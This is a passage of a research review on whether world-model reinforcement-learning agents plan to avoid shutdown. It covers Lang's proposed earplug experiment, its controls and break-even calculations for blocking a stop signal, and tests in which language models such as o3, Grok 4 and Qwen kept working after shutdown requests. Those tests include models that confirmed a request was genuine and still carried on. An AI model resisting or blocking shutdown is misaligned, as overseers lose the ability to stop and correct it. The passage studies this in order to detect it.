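A perfect model doesn't help if the search never tries the right actions. Chang and colleagues work through a case with ten possible actions at each step, where only one sequence leads to a reward. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if it is three steps long, but only about a one in ten million chance if it is ten steps long. MuZero's policy improves these odds when it already favours some of the right steps, but it has no particular reason to favour the steps that block an unfamiliar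 switch. A value function can also help by estimating after each step whether the agent is getting closer to the reward. Experimenters who want to see planned avoidance should therefore make the switch easy to block.

### Adapting to a changed ending

Suppose a robot has always delivered parcels to the nearest loading bay, and an operator then installs a panel there that cuts the robot's power. The robot spends some time near the bay and learns that deliveries there now earn less reward. If it plans well, it should head for another bay the next time it starts from across the building, even though it has not practised the new route since the change.

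van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test with this structure, borrowing from experiments that separate habit from deliberation in people and animals. An agent first learns a task with two end points, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The better end point then drops to 1. For a while the agent trains only in a small zone around it, which it can't leave. Finally, it starts from elsewhere, and the question is whether it now goes to the end point worth 2.

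On a small grid, one agent learned a table of what each action does and replanned fully with it. This agent switched at once, while standard model-free agents needed more practice across the whole grid. MuZero did not adapt effectively even on a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car must climb a hill.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test and applied it to DreamerV2 and to PlaNet, an older agent that searches with a similar world model. Each agent controlled a two-jointed arm that could reach either of two targets. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted properly after the reward changed.

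The cause was partly the agents' memory of past episodes. DreamerV2 kept training on old episodes in which the first target was still worth 4, so its model kept overestimating that target's reward. When Wan and colleagues cleared the memory when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 random episodes, the model learned the new reward correctly. But it then forgot the rewards everywhere else, because all its new experience came from the zone around the first target.

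Wan and colleagues also compared three simple agents that stored what they learned in tables instead of neural networks. All three mastered the original task equally well, but only one adapted when the task changed. One of the two that failed updated only the value of its current state, so what it learned near the changed end point never reached the rest of the grid. The researchers think this partly explains MuZero's failure, since MuZero computes new values only for states it visits. Good performance on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan around a change.

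The change closely resembles adding an off-switch, but it affected a reward, whereas a switch affects whether the episode continues. Every episode in the arm task lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so reaching a target didn't end it and DreamerV2's continuation predictor played no part. The agents were also confined to one zone after the change, while a robot that keeps working throughout the building would keep updating its memory of the other routes.

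Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found a fairly simple remedy in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When new experience arrives, their program deletes old experience only from the same part of the environment. This removes outdated rewards while preserving what the agent knows about everywhere else. Both DreamerV2 and PlaNet adapted substantially better with this change. If one of these agents walked onto a newly installed off-switch, the cause might therefore be outdated experience in its memory, and the same agent could start to avoid the switch once that experience was deleted.

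## Agents trained in generated environments

Programmers wrote the arm simulator in which DreamerV2 failed to adapt. Newer agents often train in worlds that a computer generates, but this describes different setups, not all of which give the agent a world model.

Dreamer 4 trains inside its own learned model of *Minecraft* before playing the actual game. SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, has played in worlds generated by Genie 3, a separate video model that produces new images after each key press. DeepMind's XLand is a three-dimensional playground that an ordinary program assembles according to rules.

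### A program that builds worlds

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) introduced XLand, a program that lays out terrain, places objects and gives each player a goal, such as standing near a purple cube. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with no human play to copy, and received their goals as symbols rather than sentences. The last generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

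Despite this variety, the agents were model-free, though their network had a recurrent memory and estimated values. If one of them went around an off-switch in a world it had never seen, its behavior would be much like that of the model-free agent in Cullen and colleagues' experiment, which postponed its shutdown on a new grid.

XLand has a practical advantage for shutdown experiments. Its program keeps an exact record of every object, so a switch stays in place when the agent looks away, and the program can end the episode the moment the agent crosses the switch.

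### How Dreamer 4 learns

Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded from paid players using a mouse and keyboard. It never plays the real game during training.

Training begins with the world model, which consists of a tokenizer and a dynamics model. The tokenizer compresses each video frame into a smaller set of numbers. It learns by restoring frames that are missing a random share of the image, up to 90%. The dynamics model predicts the compressed form of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. It starts with random noise and removes it in four passes, fast enough to generate 21 frames a second on a single processor. Both parts are transformers, the type of neural network that language models use, and together they have two billion parameters.

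The dynamics model needs few recorded actions. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues gave it all the video but only 100 hours of the players' key presses and mouse movements. Those 100 hours closed 85% of the gap between a model with no actions and a model with all of them on one measure of image quality, and the whole gap on another. In a second experiment, the model received actions only for the ordinary part of the game world. It still learned most of what actions do in two other regions, which look quite different and for which it had only video.

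A model like this might therefore learn what an off-switch does from videos of other robots being stopped, even if nobody had stopped the agent. Video without actions gives the policy nothing to copy directly, so these videos could teach an agent about shutdown without demonstrating how to avoid it.

Next, the researchers add policy and reward outputs. The policy learns to predict what the human player did while completing one of 20 tasks, and the reward output learns to recognise when the task is complete. The agent receives the task as a code number, not as text.

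The researchers prevent the task from directly influencing the predicted images. Otherwise the model might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and predict a diamond whatever the agent did. At this stage, they also train the dynamics model without the half of the training sequences that show a player succeeding at a task, because those would make its predictions too optimistic. The same mistake could easily spoil a shutdown experiment. If a robot's model learned mainly from successful deliveries, it would have hardly any examples of the panel cutting the power, and the robot would have no reason to avoid the panel.

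In the last phase, the policy trains on sequences generated by the world model, as in DreamerV3. Each sequence starts from a moment in the recordings. Only the policy and the value estimate change during this phase.

### The tie to human behaviour

Dreamer 4 first learns a policy from human behaviour and keeps a frozen copy of it. In the imagination phase that follows, a penalty applies to every difference between the current policy and this copy. DreamerV3 has no such penalty, and its policy is not learned from human behaviour.

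DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 also use different rules to improve the policy. DreamerV3's update depends on how far an imagined return is above or below the critic's estimate. Dreamer 4 makes actions more likely if their returns are above the estimate and less likely if they are below it, regardless of the size of the difference.

Together, these two features limit how strongly the agent can come to avoid a stop. Suppose it can either block a switch or carry on, that blocking always turns out better than expected, and that carrying on always turns out worse. Suppose also that better and worse results are equally common across the training batch as a whole. The penalty has a weight of 0.3, and it balances the pressure to change when

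odds of blocking = odds in the frozen copy × e^(2/0.3)

The factor is about 790. If the frozen copy blocks the switch once in 100 decisions, the trained policy can block it in at most 89% of decisions. That limit falls to 44% if the copy blocks the switch once in 1,000 decisions, and to below 1% if it does so once in 100,000. A larger loss of reward would not raise these limits.

Dreamer 4 could predict that a stop would greatly reduce its reward and still rarely prevent it, because human players rarely did anything similar. It could also avoid a stop mainly because the players did. Comparing the trained agent with the frozen copy helps to separate these cases. If the copy walks across the panel and the trained agent goes around it, practice in imagination must have caused the difference.

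Dreamer 4 has another weakness as a subject for shutdown experiments. It calculates returns with DreamerV3's formula, which uses a continuation flag, c, to remove all reward after an ending. But the transformer Hafner and colleagues describe predicts inputs, actions, rewards and values and has no output for c, and an imagined run has no recorded ending to copy the flag from. Unless an experimenter adds a continuation predictor, the agent can learn about a stop only from lower predicted rewards or values.

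Dreamer 4 also loses little discounted reward from a stop that is not imminent. It makes 20 decisions a second with a discount factor (γ) of 0.997, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value. Its model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds. If the agent disables a panel and then spends ten seconds elsewhere, the model may no longer have a record that the panel is off.

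### What Dreamer 4 achieved in *Minecraft*

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of the real game, each an hour long and starting with no items. A fixed sequence of tasks guided it towards a diamond. The agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

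Dreamer 4 found seven diamonds in a thousand hours, while the other agents that learned only from recordings found none. The researchers trained one of these from Gemma 3, a model that had already learned from text and images, and that agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. They also tested Dreamer 4's policy before it practiced in imagination. The practice made the agent faster and more successful, and it helped most with the hardest items.

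This is the best evidence that consequences an agent has only imagined can change what it does in a real environment. DreamerV3 is weaker evidence because it keeps playing the real game while it trains.

Human players attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier *Minecraft* model. Items in the player's inventory still sometimes changed for no reason, which would matter if one of them were the tool for disabling a switch.

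DreamerV3 is a cleaner test subject than Dreamer 4 because it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data, though with simplified crafting controls. Dreamer 4's human demonstrations are a bigger problem than its transformer. The transformer may make the agent look more like a language model, but it learned from video, not from stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

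### SIMA 2 and the worlds of Genie 3

SIMA 2's training did include such stories. The SIMA Team (2025) started with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's Gemini language models, and trained it on a mixture of video-game play and Gemini's original training data. Most of the mixture was human gameplay. SIMA 2 receives the same screen image a player would see and outputs key presses and mouse movements as text.

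SIMA 2 can also write out its reasoning before it acts. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house and went there. It learned to do this from examples with reasoning written by another Gemini model. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it mainly for completing tasks and answering questions correctly. In the games it was trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as people.

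If SIMA 2 avoided an off-switch, the cause could be Gemini's training text, the human players' demonstrations or the rewards. The agent has no separate world model to search, so any planning would have to happen inside the language model or in the reasoning it writes. Experimenters can read the written reasoning, but a sentence in it about losing reward could be an imitation of human writing.

The switch would also have to interrupt an unfinished task. The SIMA Team included examples in which the agent does nothing after completing a task, and some of the team's tests limit how many actions the agent may take after that point. Shutting SIMA 2 down after it finishes a task would therefore not hurt its performance.

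Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes trials in worlds that Genie 3 generated from a text description or a single image. SIMA 2 had never seen these worlds, but it found its way around, understood instructions and made progress towards its goals. The SIMA Team assessed the trials qualitatively. According to The Decoder, Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and responds only to its actions, so the task can't bias the world in the agent's favour.

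SIMA 2 also trained in some Genie worlds. Gemini proposed tasks and estimated a reward for each attempt, and the next version of the agent then trained on these attempts. Whether an interruption lowers such an agent's reward depends on how Gemini scores unfinished attempts. If Gemini rewards sensible behaviour up to the interruption, the agent may lose very little.

This closely resembles Dreamer's imagination training, since in both cases a policy learns from events that a neural network generated. But Dreamer's imagined *Minecraft* predicts what will happen in the real game, so the agent learns to avoid a loss it hasn't yet suffered. When SIMA 2 plays in a Genie world, that world doesn't predict another game, so a stop there is an actual stop rather than a predicted one. If a developer trained a robot's policy in a generated warehouse and then put the robot in a real one, however, Genie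 would be serving as the robot's world model, and any shutdown avoidance the robot carried over would have come from predicted shutdowns.

### Genie 4

DeepMind is already trying out robotics simulations with Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3 announced in October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Genie 4 adds sound, more realistic physics and more natural human movement. Users can change the weather or bring in new characters while the simulation runs. Genie 3 already allowed changes of this kind by text prompt (Ball and Spencer, *Genie 3*).

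Gemini models now help Genie 4 generate environments. Google DeepMind says on its product page, *Genie 4*, that Gemini Omni keeps the simulation close to how real things look and behave. Other Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and plan what should happen as the world changes. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash divides a complex prompt into steps, monitors the scene and revises the steps if the user intervenes. In DeepMind's robotics example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives each step as a caption while it generates the video.

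This steering is a problem for experimenters who want to keep human writing out of a shutdown experiment. If the experimenter types that an operator presses the off-switch, Gemini may influence what happens next, and Gemini was trained on human text, including fiction in which robots keep running after someone switches them off. An agent never trained on text could learn from such a world that off-switches don't always work, or that machines tend to resist them. Human writing would then have affected the agent's behaviour through the environment.

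Google DeepMind says a Genie 4 world supports at most around a minute of continuous interaction, but Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. DeepMind also warns that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer runs, after several complex prompted changes, or when the user moves around the scene.

### What counts as an ending

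Genie 4 generates only pictures and sound, so another program has to supply the rewards and decide when an episode ends. Shutdown could mean that this program ends the session when the robot crosses a panel. It could also mean that the video continues but the robot goes limp and its controls stop working, much as they do on the tile in the *AI Safety Gridworlds* warehouse. Every session also ends after about a minute, whatever the agent does.

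An agent has less to lose from being shut down in a short session. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each second of work, with no discounting, and has 50 seconds left when it notices a switch that may stop it at once. Disabling the switch takes 10 seconds, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a stop is above 10/50, or 20%. In a ten-minute session with 590 seconds left, the threshold would be 10/590, or 1.7%. These figures assume that no reward counts after the session ends. With Pardo and colleagues' correction for time limits, the agent would have more to lose from a stop.

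Drift can remove the reason to disable the switch even when the risk is high. Suppose the chance of a stop is 50% and 50 seconds are left. Carrying on is worth 25 points on average, and disabling the switch is worth 40 if it stays disabled. But if the switch starts working again four times out of five once the robot has turned away, the chance of a stop after disabling it is 40%, and disabling it is worth only 24 points on average. A robot that leaves the switch alone has then made the right choice for an unreliable world, and the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a switch that works properly.

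An off-switch test would involve the conditions in which DeepMind expects drift. The agent has to leave the panel, do something elsewhere and come back, and an experimenter who adds the switch by prompt halfway through also edits the scene. Labels are unreliable too, because Genie 4 often produces legible text only when the original description of the world includes it.

A world model trained in such an environment would have trouble for the same reasons. If the panel sometimes disappears and only sometimes stops the robot, the model will learn an average of these cases. The experimenter could record separately whether the switch is on and end the session accordingly, but the generated images might then not match the record. For now, an environment in which an ordinary program controls the switch is better for this experiment, even if it looks much less realistic.

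The table compares the agents. "Text" means training on written language. The XLand entry covers the 2021 agents. A later XLand agent, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), used a transformer for memory.

| Agent | Transformer | Text | Human demonstrations | Search | Termination predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | No | No | No | Yes | Only through predicted value and reward |
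| DreamerV3 | No | No | No | No | Yes, as a continuation probability |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Flag in the return formula, but no predictor described |
| XLand agents (2021) | No | No | No | No | Only through estimated value |
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No separate prediction |

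## A proposed test with a stop signal the agent can block

Thornley uses MuZero as an example of an agent that people can safely switch off, because it "doesn't know that we humans could shut it down" and can't prevent it. Leon Lang, who took part in a training programme for AI safety researchers in winter 2022, proposed an experiment that would give MuZero information about shutdown and a way to prevent it. The agent would learn to stand still whenever an alert sounds, and could later put in earplugs.

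The alert interrupts the agent without terminating it. It doesn't physically stop the agent, as the tile in *AI Safety Gridworlds* does. The agent stops only because training penalised it for doing anything else. Lang adapted the idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who suggested giving an AI system a secret input that would make it do nothing. Lang worried that an agent able to predict the delay would block the signal as soon as it could.

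### The three phases

The agent moves around a grid with walls and can observe all of it. Apart from its position, three true-or-false variables matter:

- f_alert: the alert is sounding.
- f_able: the agent has earplugs it can use.
- f_earplugged: the agent has put them in.

The agent has six actions: do nothing, put in the earplugs, or move in one of four directions. The earplug action has no effect if f_able is false. Otherwise, it sets f_earplugged to true and f_alert to false for the rest of the episode.

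In phase one every reward is zero. The agent moves around the grid, perhaps with a bonus for exploring, while its model learns how the grid works. In Lang's story, a future AI uses general knowledge to infer what earplugs do. A small agent can't be expected to do that, so in the experiment it learns by using the earplugs and observing that the alert never sounds again.

Phase two adds goals, marked cells that give a reward. Some grids have two goals with different rewards, so that the agent learns to weigh reward against distance, and some have no goals. The alert sounds at random times and lasts several steps, during which any action except doing nothing brings a negative reward, such as -1. Lang made the timing random because an agent that could set off the alert by acting badly might become too cautious to learn.

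The agent has no access to earplugs during phase two. Lang excluded them for realism, since developers who saw an agent block their alert would take the earplugs away. The restriction also makes the experiment much more informative, because the agent has never reached a goal while wearing earplugs. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained, by contrast, had pressed buttons like the one in their test many times and collected more coins as a result.

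In phase three the agent has a goal and earplugs together for the first time. Lang predicts that it will put the earplugs in on its first step and then walk to the goal. Without a goal it should put them in less often, because it has nothing to gain. He also expects it to stop using them at some predictable point as the goal gets closer or the goal's displayed reward gets smaller.

Phase one is a form of what psychologists call latent learning. Edward Tolman described experiments in which rats learned about a maze before they had any reason to use that knowledge. *Latent learning* (2025) applies the idea to artificial agents in mazes that each contain 20 objects. The agents train to find 15 of the objects on cue and are then tested on the other five, which they have passed many times. Lang's test is more demanding because the agent has to use a fact it learned without reward to protect a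 reward it learned about later.

### When the earplugs are worth using

Suppose the goal is 20 moves away. Before each move there is a 5% chance that the alert starts, and if it does, the agent stands still for four steps. The expected delay is

20 × 0.05 × 4 = 4 steps

The trip takes an average of 24 steps without the earplugs and 21 with them, including the one step needed to put them in, so blocking the alert saves the agent three steps on average.

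When the goal is only three moves away, the expected delay is 0.6 steps, so putting in the earplugs wastes time. The break-even point is five moves, where the expected delay is exactly one step. An agent that plans should change its behaviour near that distance, whereas an agent that puts in earplugs out of habit has no particular reason to.

The experimenter can also calculate beforehand how the break-even point shifts with the alert's frequency. The break-even point is 12.5 moves if the alert starts before 2% of moves, and 2.5 moves if it starts before 10%. This shift is better evidence than a sharp change at any one distance, because the two choices are worth nearly the same close to the break-even point, so small errors in the model can change which one the agent makes.

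The number of steps matters to this agent only because of discounting. With γ at 1 and a reward only at the goal, arriving late is worth as much as arriving early, so the agent has no reason to block the stop signal. With γ at 0.997, MuZero's usual figure in Atari, a goal worth 1 and 20 moves away has a value of 0.933 without the earplugs and 0.942 with them. A trained network could easily miss a difference of less than 1%. With γ at 0.9, the values are 0.095 and 0.122, a gain of 27%, and the break-even point is still only about six moves. The experiment therefore needs a lower γ or a small penalty for every step.

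Lang's rules leave a loophole. The earplugs also silence an alert that has already started, so the agent could wait and put them in only if an alert sounds. Over 20 moves the alert sounds at least once in 64% of trips, so waiting would take 0.64 steps on average instead of one. The penalty for acting during an alert counts against waiting, but a penalty of 1 may be too small. If the goal is worth 50, γ is 0.9 and the alert starts when the agent is ten moves away, putting in the earplugs at once is worth 16.4 and standing still is worth at most 12.7. Putting them in is also worth more at every other distance up to 20 moves, so the break-even point at five moves disappears.

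A small penalty can fail even without earplugs. When a goal worth 10 is one move away, walking during the alert is worth 9 and standing still is worth 6.6. A penalty at least as large as the goal's reward fixes both problems.

### What could go wrong

Lang, who had never worked professionally on reinforcement learning and had only skimmed the MuZero paper, listed many doubts. Two concern combinations the agent has never encountered. It has never collected a reward while f_able or f_earplugged was true, so it might generalise as though goals are worth nothing then. Its model has also never predicted the effect of earplugs when a goal is on the grid. Lang thought it would probably generalise correctly in both cases, since neither variable had ever affected the other.

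He was less sure that such simple goals would teach an agent to weigh probabilities and delays at all. This is less of a problem for MuZero than for most agents, because its search adds up discounted rewards in every task.

Lang's doubt about phase one is more serious. If every reward and value is zero, a MuZero network can predict them all correctly by always predicting zero, and it can do so without recording the earplugs in its hidden state. Lang noticed that the only training signal left would come from predicting the agent's own actions. He concluded that the model would probably have to keep training in phase two, but phase two contains no earplugs to learn about.

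The best remedy is a model that also learns to predict what the agent will observe. Dreamer's model does this, as did one of the MuZero variants described earlier. The agent in *MuDreamer* (2024), which draws on MuZero's approach, may be a poor choice because it learns by predicting future rewards, without reconstructing images.

The model must also remember phase one. DreamerV2 had trouble in the arm task that Wan and colleagues used, whether or not it kept its old episodes, and *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that ordinary Dreamer agents also failed in a randomised version of the task. Remembering should be easier in Lang's test, because nothing the agent learned in phase one becomes false later, as long as no goal markers appear in phase one with a reward of zero. The experimenter can therefore keep the old episodes in memory.

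MuZero's value network creates a further difficulty, which Lang doesn't discuss. A search of 50 simulations will rarely reach a goal 21 steps ahead, so it has to rely on estimated values. The value network learned these in phase two, where an alert could always interrupt a quiet spell. If the network's estimates don't depend on f_earplugged, it will give a quiet state the same value with earplugs as without, and the search will treat putting them in as a wasted step. MuZero could then predict the effect of the earplugs correctly and still not put them in.

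Wan and colleagues describe this type of failure generally as one where a model's predictions can depend on how the agent behaved during training. Van Seijen and colleagues had earlier measured the effect in simple table-based agents by counting the training each needed to adapt to a changed goal, expressed as the equivalent number of steps of complete failure. The figure was about 1,700 for an agent whose model predicted one step ahead, about 25,000 when the model predicted the result of two steps of the agent's usual behaviour, and about 35,000 with five steps.

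The search may also never try the earplugs. They did nothing throughout phase two, so the policy that guides the search will have learned to give them a very low probability. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving all six actions equal probability at the start of each search. Each action then has a probability of 17%, above the 13% that an untried action needs in the earlier example with 50 simulations.

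Random alerts are a problem for MuZero too. Van Seijen and colleagues warn that a model which predicts only an average outcome can build up large errors in a random environment. A visible countdown would avoid this. If the alert always starts after five moves and lasts four steps, the earplugs save three steps when the goal is six or more moves away and waste one when it is nearer. With goals between two and ten moves away, the search could reach the goal instead of relying on doubtful value estimates. The experimenter could move the break-even point by changing the countdown.

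### A stronger version

Lang's main control is the grid without a goal. He also suggested comparing MuZero's policy with the result of its search, and altering its hidden state to see whether its choices change. The fuller design below extends his proposal by combining these ideas with methods from the experiments on adaptation and planning.

Before phase three, the experimenter checks the model by giving it a grid with a goal and earplugs, having it simulate putting them in, and reading off whether it predicts silence. If the model fails this check, the agent's behavior isn't evidence about planning. Wan and colleagues similarly judge how well an agent adapts only if it has first mastered the original task. The model's estimate of how often alerts occur also matters. If the true rate is 5% and the model has learned 2%, a good planner will switch at 12.5 moves and appear to have made a mistake.

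**Earplugs that don't work.** A second group of agents gets the same training, except that the earplugs don't affect the alert in phase one. These agents handle the earplugs as often as the main group and get the same exploration bonus, if there is one. If both groups put the earplugs in equally often in phase three, knowledge of what the earplugs do can't explain the main group's behavior. This is probably the most useful single control, and it takes few extra resources.

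A third group has working earplugs in phase two, but only on grids where the goal is at least 15 moves away. Blocking is always worthwhile on those grids, so these agents can form a habit of it, and the experimenter can see how agents with that habit behave when the goal is three moves away. To test whether agents are drawn to unfamiliar things, phase three can include a hat that takes one step to put on and does nothing. An agent drawn to novelty should put on the hat as well as the earplugs.

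**No goal.** Lang's control needs a small change. If there is nothing to gain, putting in earplugs is as good as any other action, and MuZero's rescaling of values can turn a tiny error into a clear preference. An agent that sometimes moves by mistake during an alert would also have a reason to block the alert, to avoid the penalty for moving. With a small penalty for putting in the earplugs and no random exploration, a planner should leave them alone.

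This control also bears on an explanation in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). The paper describes an agent whose human wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful, so an agent that confuses usefulness with reward may stay on to keep collecting credit for them, which makes staying on an end in itself. If Lang's agent had come to value silence in this way, it would give up reward for earplugs even on an empty grid.

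Doubling the goal's reward doubles the value of both choices, so this alone should not change which one the agent prefers. A penalty for using the earplugs should make the size of the reward matter. For example, at γ = 0.9, with the goal 20 moves away and a penalty of 0.1, blocking the signal has the higher expected return only if the goal's reward is more than about 3.8.

**Rewards below zero.** An alert only delays the agent, so this test needs a version in which the signal ends the episode. Suppose the signal has a 5% chance of ending the episode before each move, the goal is 20 moves away and worth 10, and there is no discounting. The trip is worth 10 with the signal blocked and 3.6 without. Now subtract 1 from the reward for every step. The trip is then worth -11 with the signal blocked and -8.6 without, so a planner should leave the signal alone, as we would expect from the theorem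 about negative rewards. The agent has to learn about the penalty in phase two, while it still has no way to block the signal. A reader of Lang's proposal suggested a related reversal, in which the agent earns a reward for standing still during the alert. If the reward is large enough, a planner should try to set off the alert.

The experimenter tests the same trained MuZero on the same grids with its full search and with its policy alone. The policy has never trained on a grid with both a goal and earplugs, so if the agent blocks the stop signal only when it uses search, that is strong evidence that the blocking comes from planning at the moment of choice. The experimenter has to stop all learning before the test, because otherwise the policy would soon begin to copy the search. Dreamer has no search to remove. Before the test, it needs some practice from the new starting positions inside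 its world model, but none in the real environment.

A model-free Q-learning agent trained on the same episodes learns from phase two that the earplug action wastes a step. No reward in its training data contradicts this, so it should not use the earplugs. If it does, it may have generalised by luck or learned to plan internally, as the Sokoban agent did.

The most direct test changes what the model predicts and leaves the environment as it is. In the version where the signal ends the episode, the experimenter can fix Dreamer's predicted continuation probability at 1, train the agent on imagined trajectories, and see whether it stops blocking the signal. The critic must not train on real episodes during this time, or it will still learn how much reward the agent loses when it is stopped. MuZero does not predict a continuation probability, so the experimenter would have to alter its hidden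 state instead and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

The test needs many training runs, because a thousand episodes with one network are still evidence about only one agent. If chance differences in training led half of all agents to use the earplugs, five out of five agents would use them in one experiment out of 32. That is too often to rule out chance when there are this many comparisons. Twenty out of twenty would use them about once in a million experiments. Cullen and colleagues used only five runs for each method.

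The table gives the pattern that each explanation predicts. The habit column describes agents whose earlier training rewarded them for blocking.

| Test | Planning | Reinforced habit | Attraction to novelty | Model failed to learn what the earplugs do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction after the earplugs go in | Silence | Could be either | Could be either | Alerts continue |
| Distant goal | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks rarely or erratically |
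| Goal nearer than the break-even point | Stops blocking | Still blocks | Still blocks | No clear change |
| Rarer alerts | Break-even point moves further away | Little change | No change | No clear change |
| No goal, small charge | Doesn't block | May still block | May still block | No clear pattern |
| Trained with earplugs that don't work | Doesn't block | Blocks if a bonus rewarded their use | Blocks | Same as the main group |
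| Useless hat | Ignores it | Ignores it | Puts it on | No clear pattern |
| Search switched off | Blocks less, unless the policy has absorbed the plan | Still blocks | Probably still blocks | No clear change |
| Stop edited out of the model | Stops blocking | Still blocks | Still blocks | No clear change |
| Signal ends the episode, rewards below zero | Doesn't block | Still blocks at first | Still blocks | No clear pattern |

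No single row is enough to show whether an agent is planning. For example, an agent that had learned by practice to use earplugs only on long trips would also stop using them near the break-even point, though it would be slow to adjust when the alerts became rarer. An agent that blocks the alert only with search on, and only when its model predicts a delay, is still planning, even if it plans badly and switches at nine moves instead of five.

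If the agent doesn't block the stop signal, the experimenter needs to check whether it could have learned to. Wan and colleagues recommend a last phase in which the agent trains on the whole changed task. In Lang's test, the agent would keep training with goals and earplugs together. If it still never uses the earplugs, the fault may lie in its exploration or settings, and the earlier result is weak evidence about planning. Total reward can also be misleading. In one of Wan and colleagues' grids, a model-free agent scored higher after the change than two agents with world models because it kept going to the old end point, which still gave a small reward, while the other two mostly wandered back and forth. An experimenter should therefore count how often the agent uses the earplugs, whatever its score.

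### The state of direct testing

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published run of Lang's experiment, and no similar test of shutdown avoidance in MuZero, Dreamer or any other agent with a learned world model. Somebody may have run such a test without publishing it, or published one under a description that the search missed.

In published work, researchers have given model-free agents a switch and, separately, given world-model agents a changed environment without a switch. Cullen and colleagues reviewed proposals for making agents accept shutdown and named three that came with experiments: safe interruptibility, Hudson's method and their own. Their next steps are to test larger reinforcement learning agents in a set of video games and language-model agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and they don't mention learned world models.

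The closest measurement on MuZero comes from van Seijen and colleagues. In their hill-climbing task, MuZero's best result was equivalent to about 2,200 training steps of complete failure before it adapted to the changed goal. The figure was about 7,300 for a model-free agent and would be zero for an ideal planner. So MuZero made some use of its model, but not enough to respond correctly straight away. The result also depended on the amount of random exploration in the search. Halving or doubling the best setting raised MuZero's figure to roughly double or more, and at three times that setting MuZero no longer learned the task.

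On this evidence, an unmodified MuZero would probably fail Lang's test for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Its model has little to learn from in a phase without rewards, and its values would not reflect the benefit of the earplugs. A version that predicts observations, with a countdown and nearby goals, would have a much better chance. The environment is small, and van Seijen and colleagues used a publicly available implementation of MuZero, so cost is probably not the obstacle. One reader of Lang's proposal thought a beginner with a little machine learning experience could run the test.

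## What the results could say about language models

If somebody ran Lang's test and the agent put in its earplugs, the finding would be about a small program on a grid. The question arose because language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and researchers still dispute why. Lang's agent isn't trained on text, so its behaviour could help resolve only part of that dispute.

### Language models that are told to stop

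In a widely discussed experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through, the researchers told it that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

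The models avoided shutdown much less often when the instructions were clearer. When the researchers told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they put shutdown above every other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could comply by running the command again, and none of them avoided shutdown. The models also complied after learning that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that the original experiment is weak evidence that models resist requests that are clear and explained.

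But a clear instruction can stop an agent from acting on a calculation that it still makes. The sorting robot valued disabling its switch at 97 and carrying on at 79.2. If its designer raised the penalty for disabling the switch from 2 to 20, disabling it would be worth 79 and the robot would leave it alone, though its model would still predict the same loss from a stop. An instruction that outranks the task could work in the same way. The DeepMind result is therefore good evidence against a drive to survive that overrides instructions, but much weaker evidence that the models never inferred that shutdown would keep them from finishing.

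Those models are now more than a year old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of coding work. Each model could use a tool to check that a request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), 1.4% in sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2). The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

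Doubt about who was asking explains part of this. In 39% of the failures on the command-line tasks, the model remarked that the request looked suspicious. In a smaller set of tests without the checking tool, Qwen's failure rate on these tasks was 47.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed 23% of the time without the tool and 0% with it. Such caution can be useful. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

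Doubt can't explain every case, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Some of those models cited unfinished work. Others may only have picked the wrong reply. In 18.5% of the failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but used the response meant for postponing.

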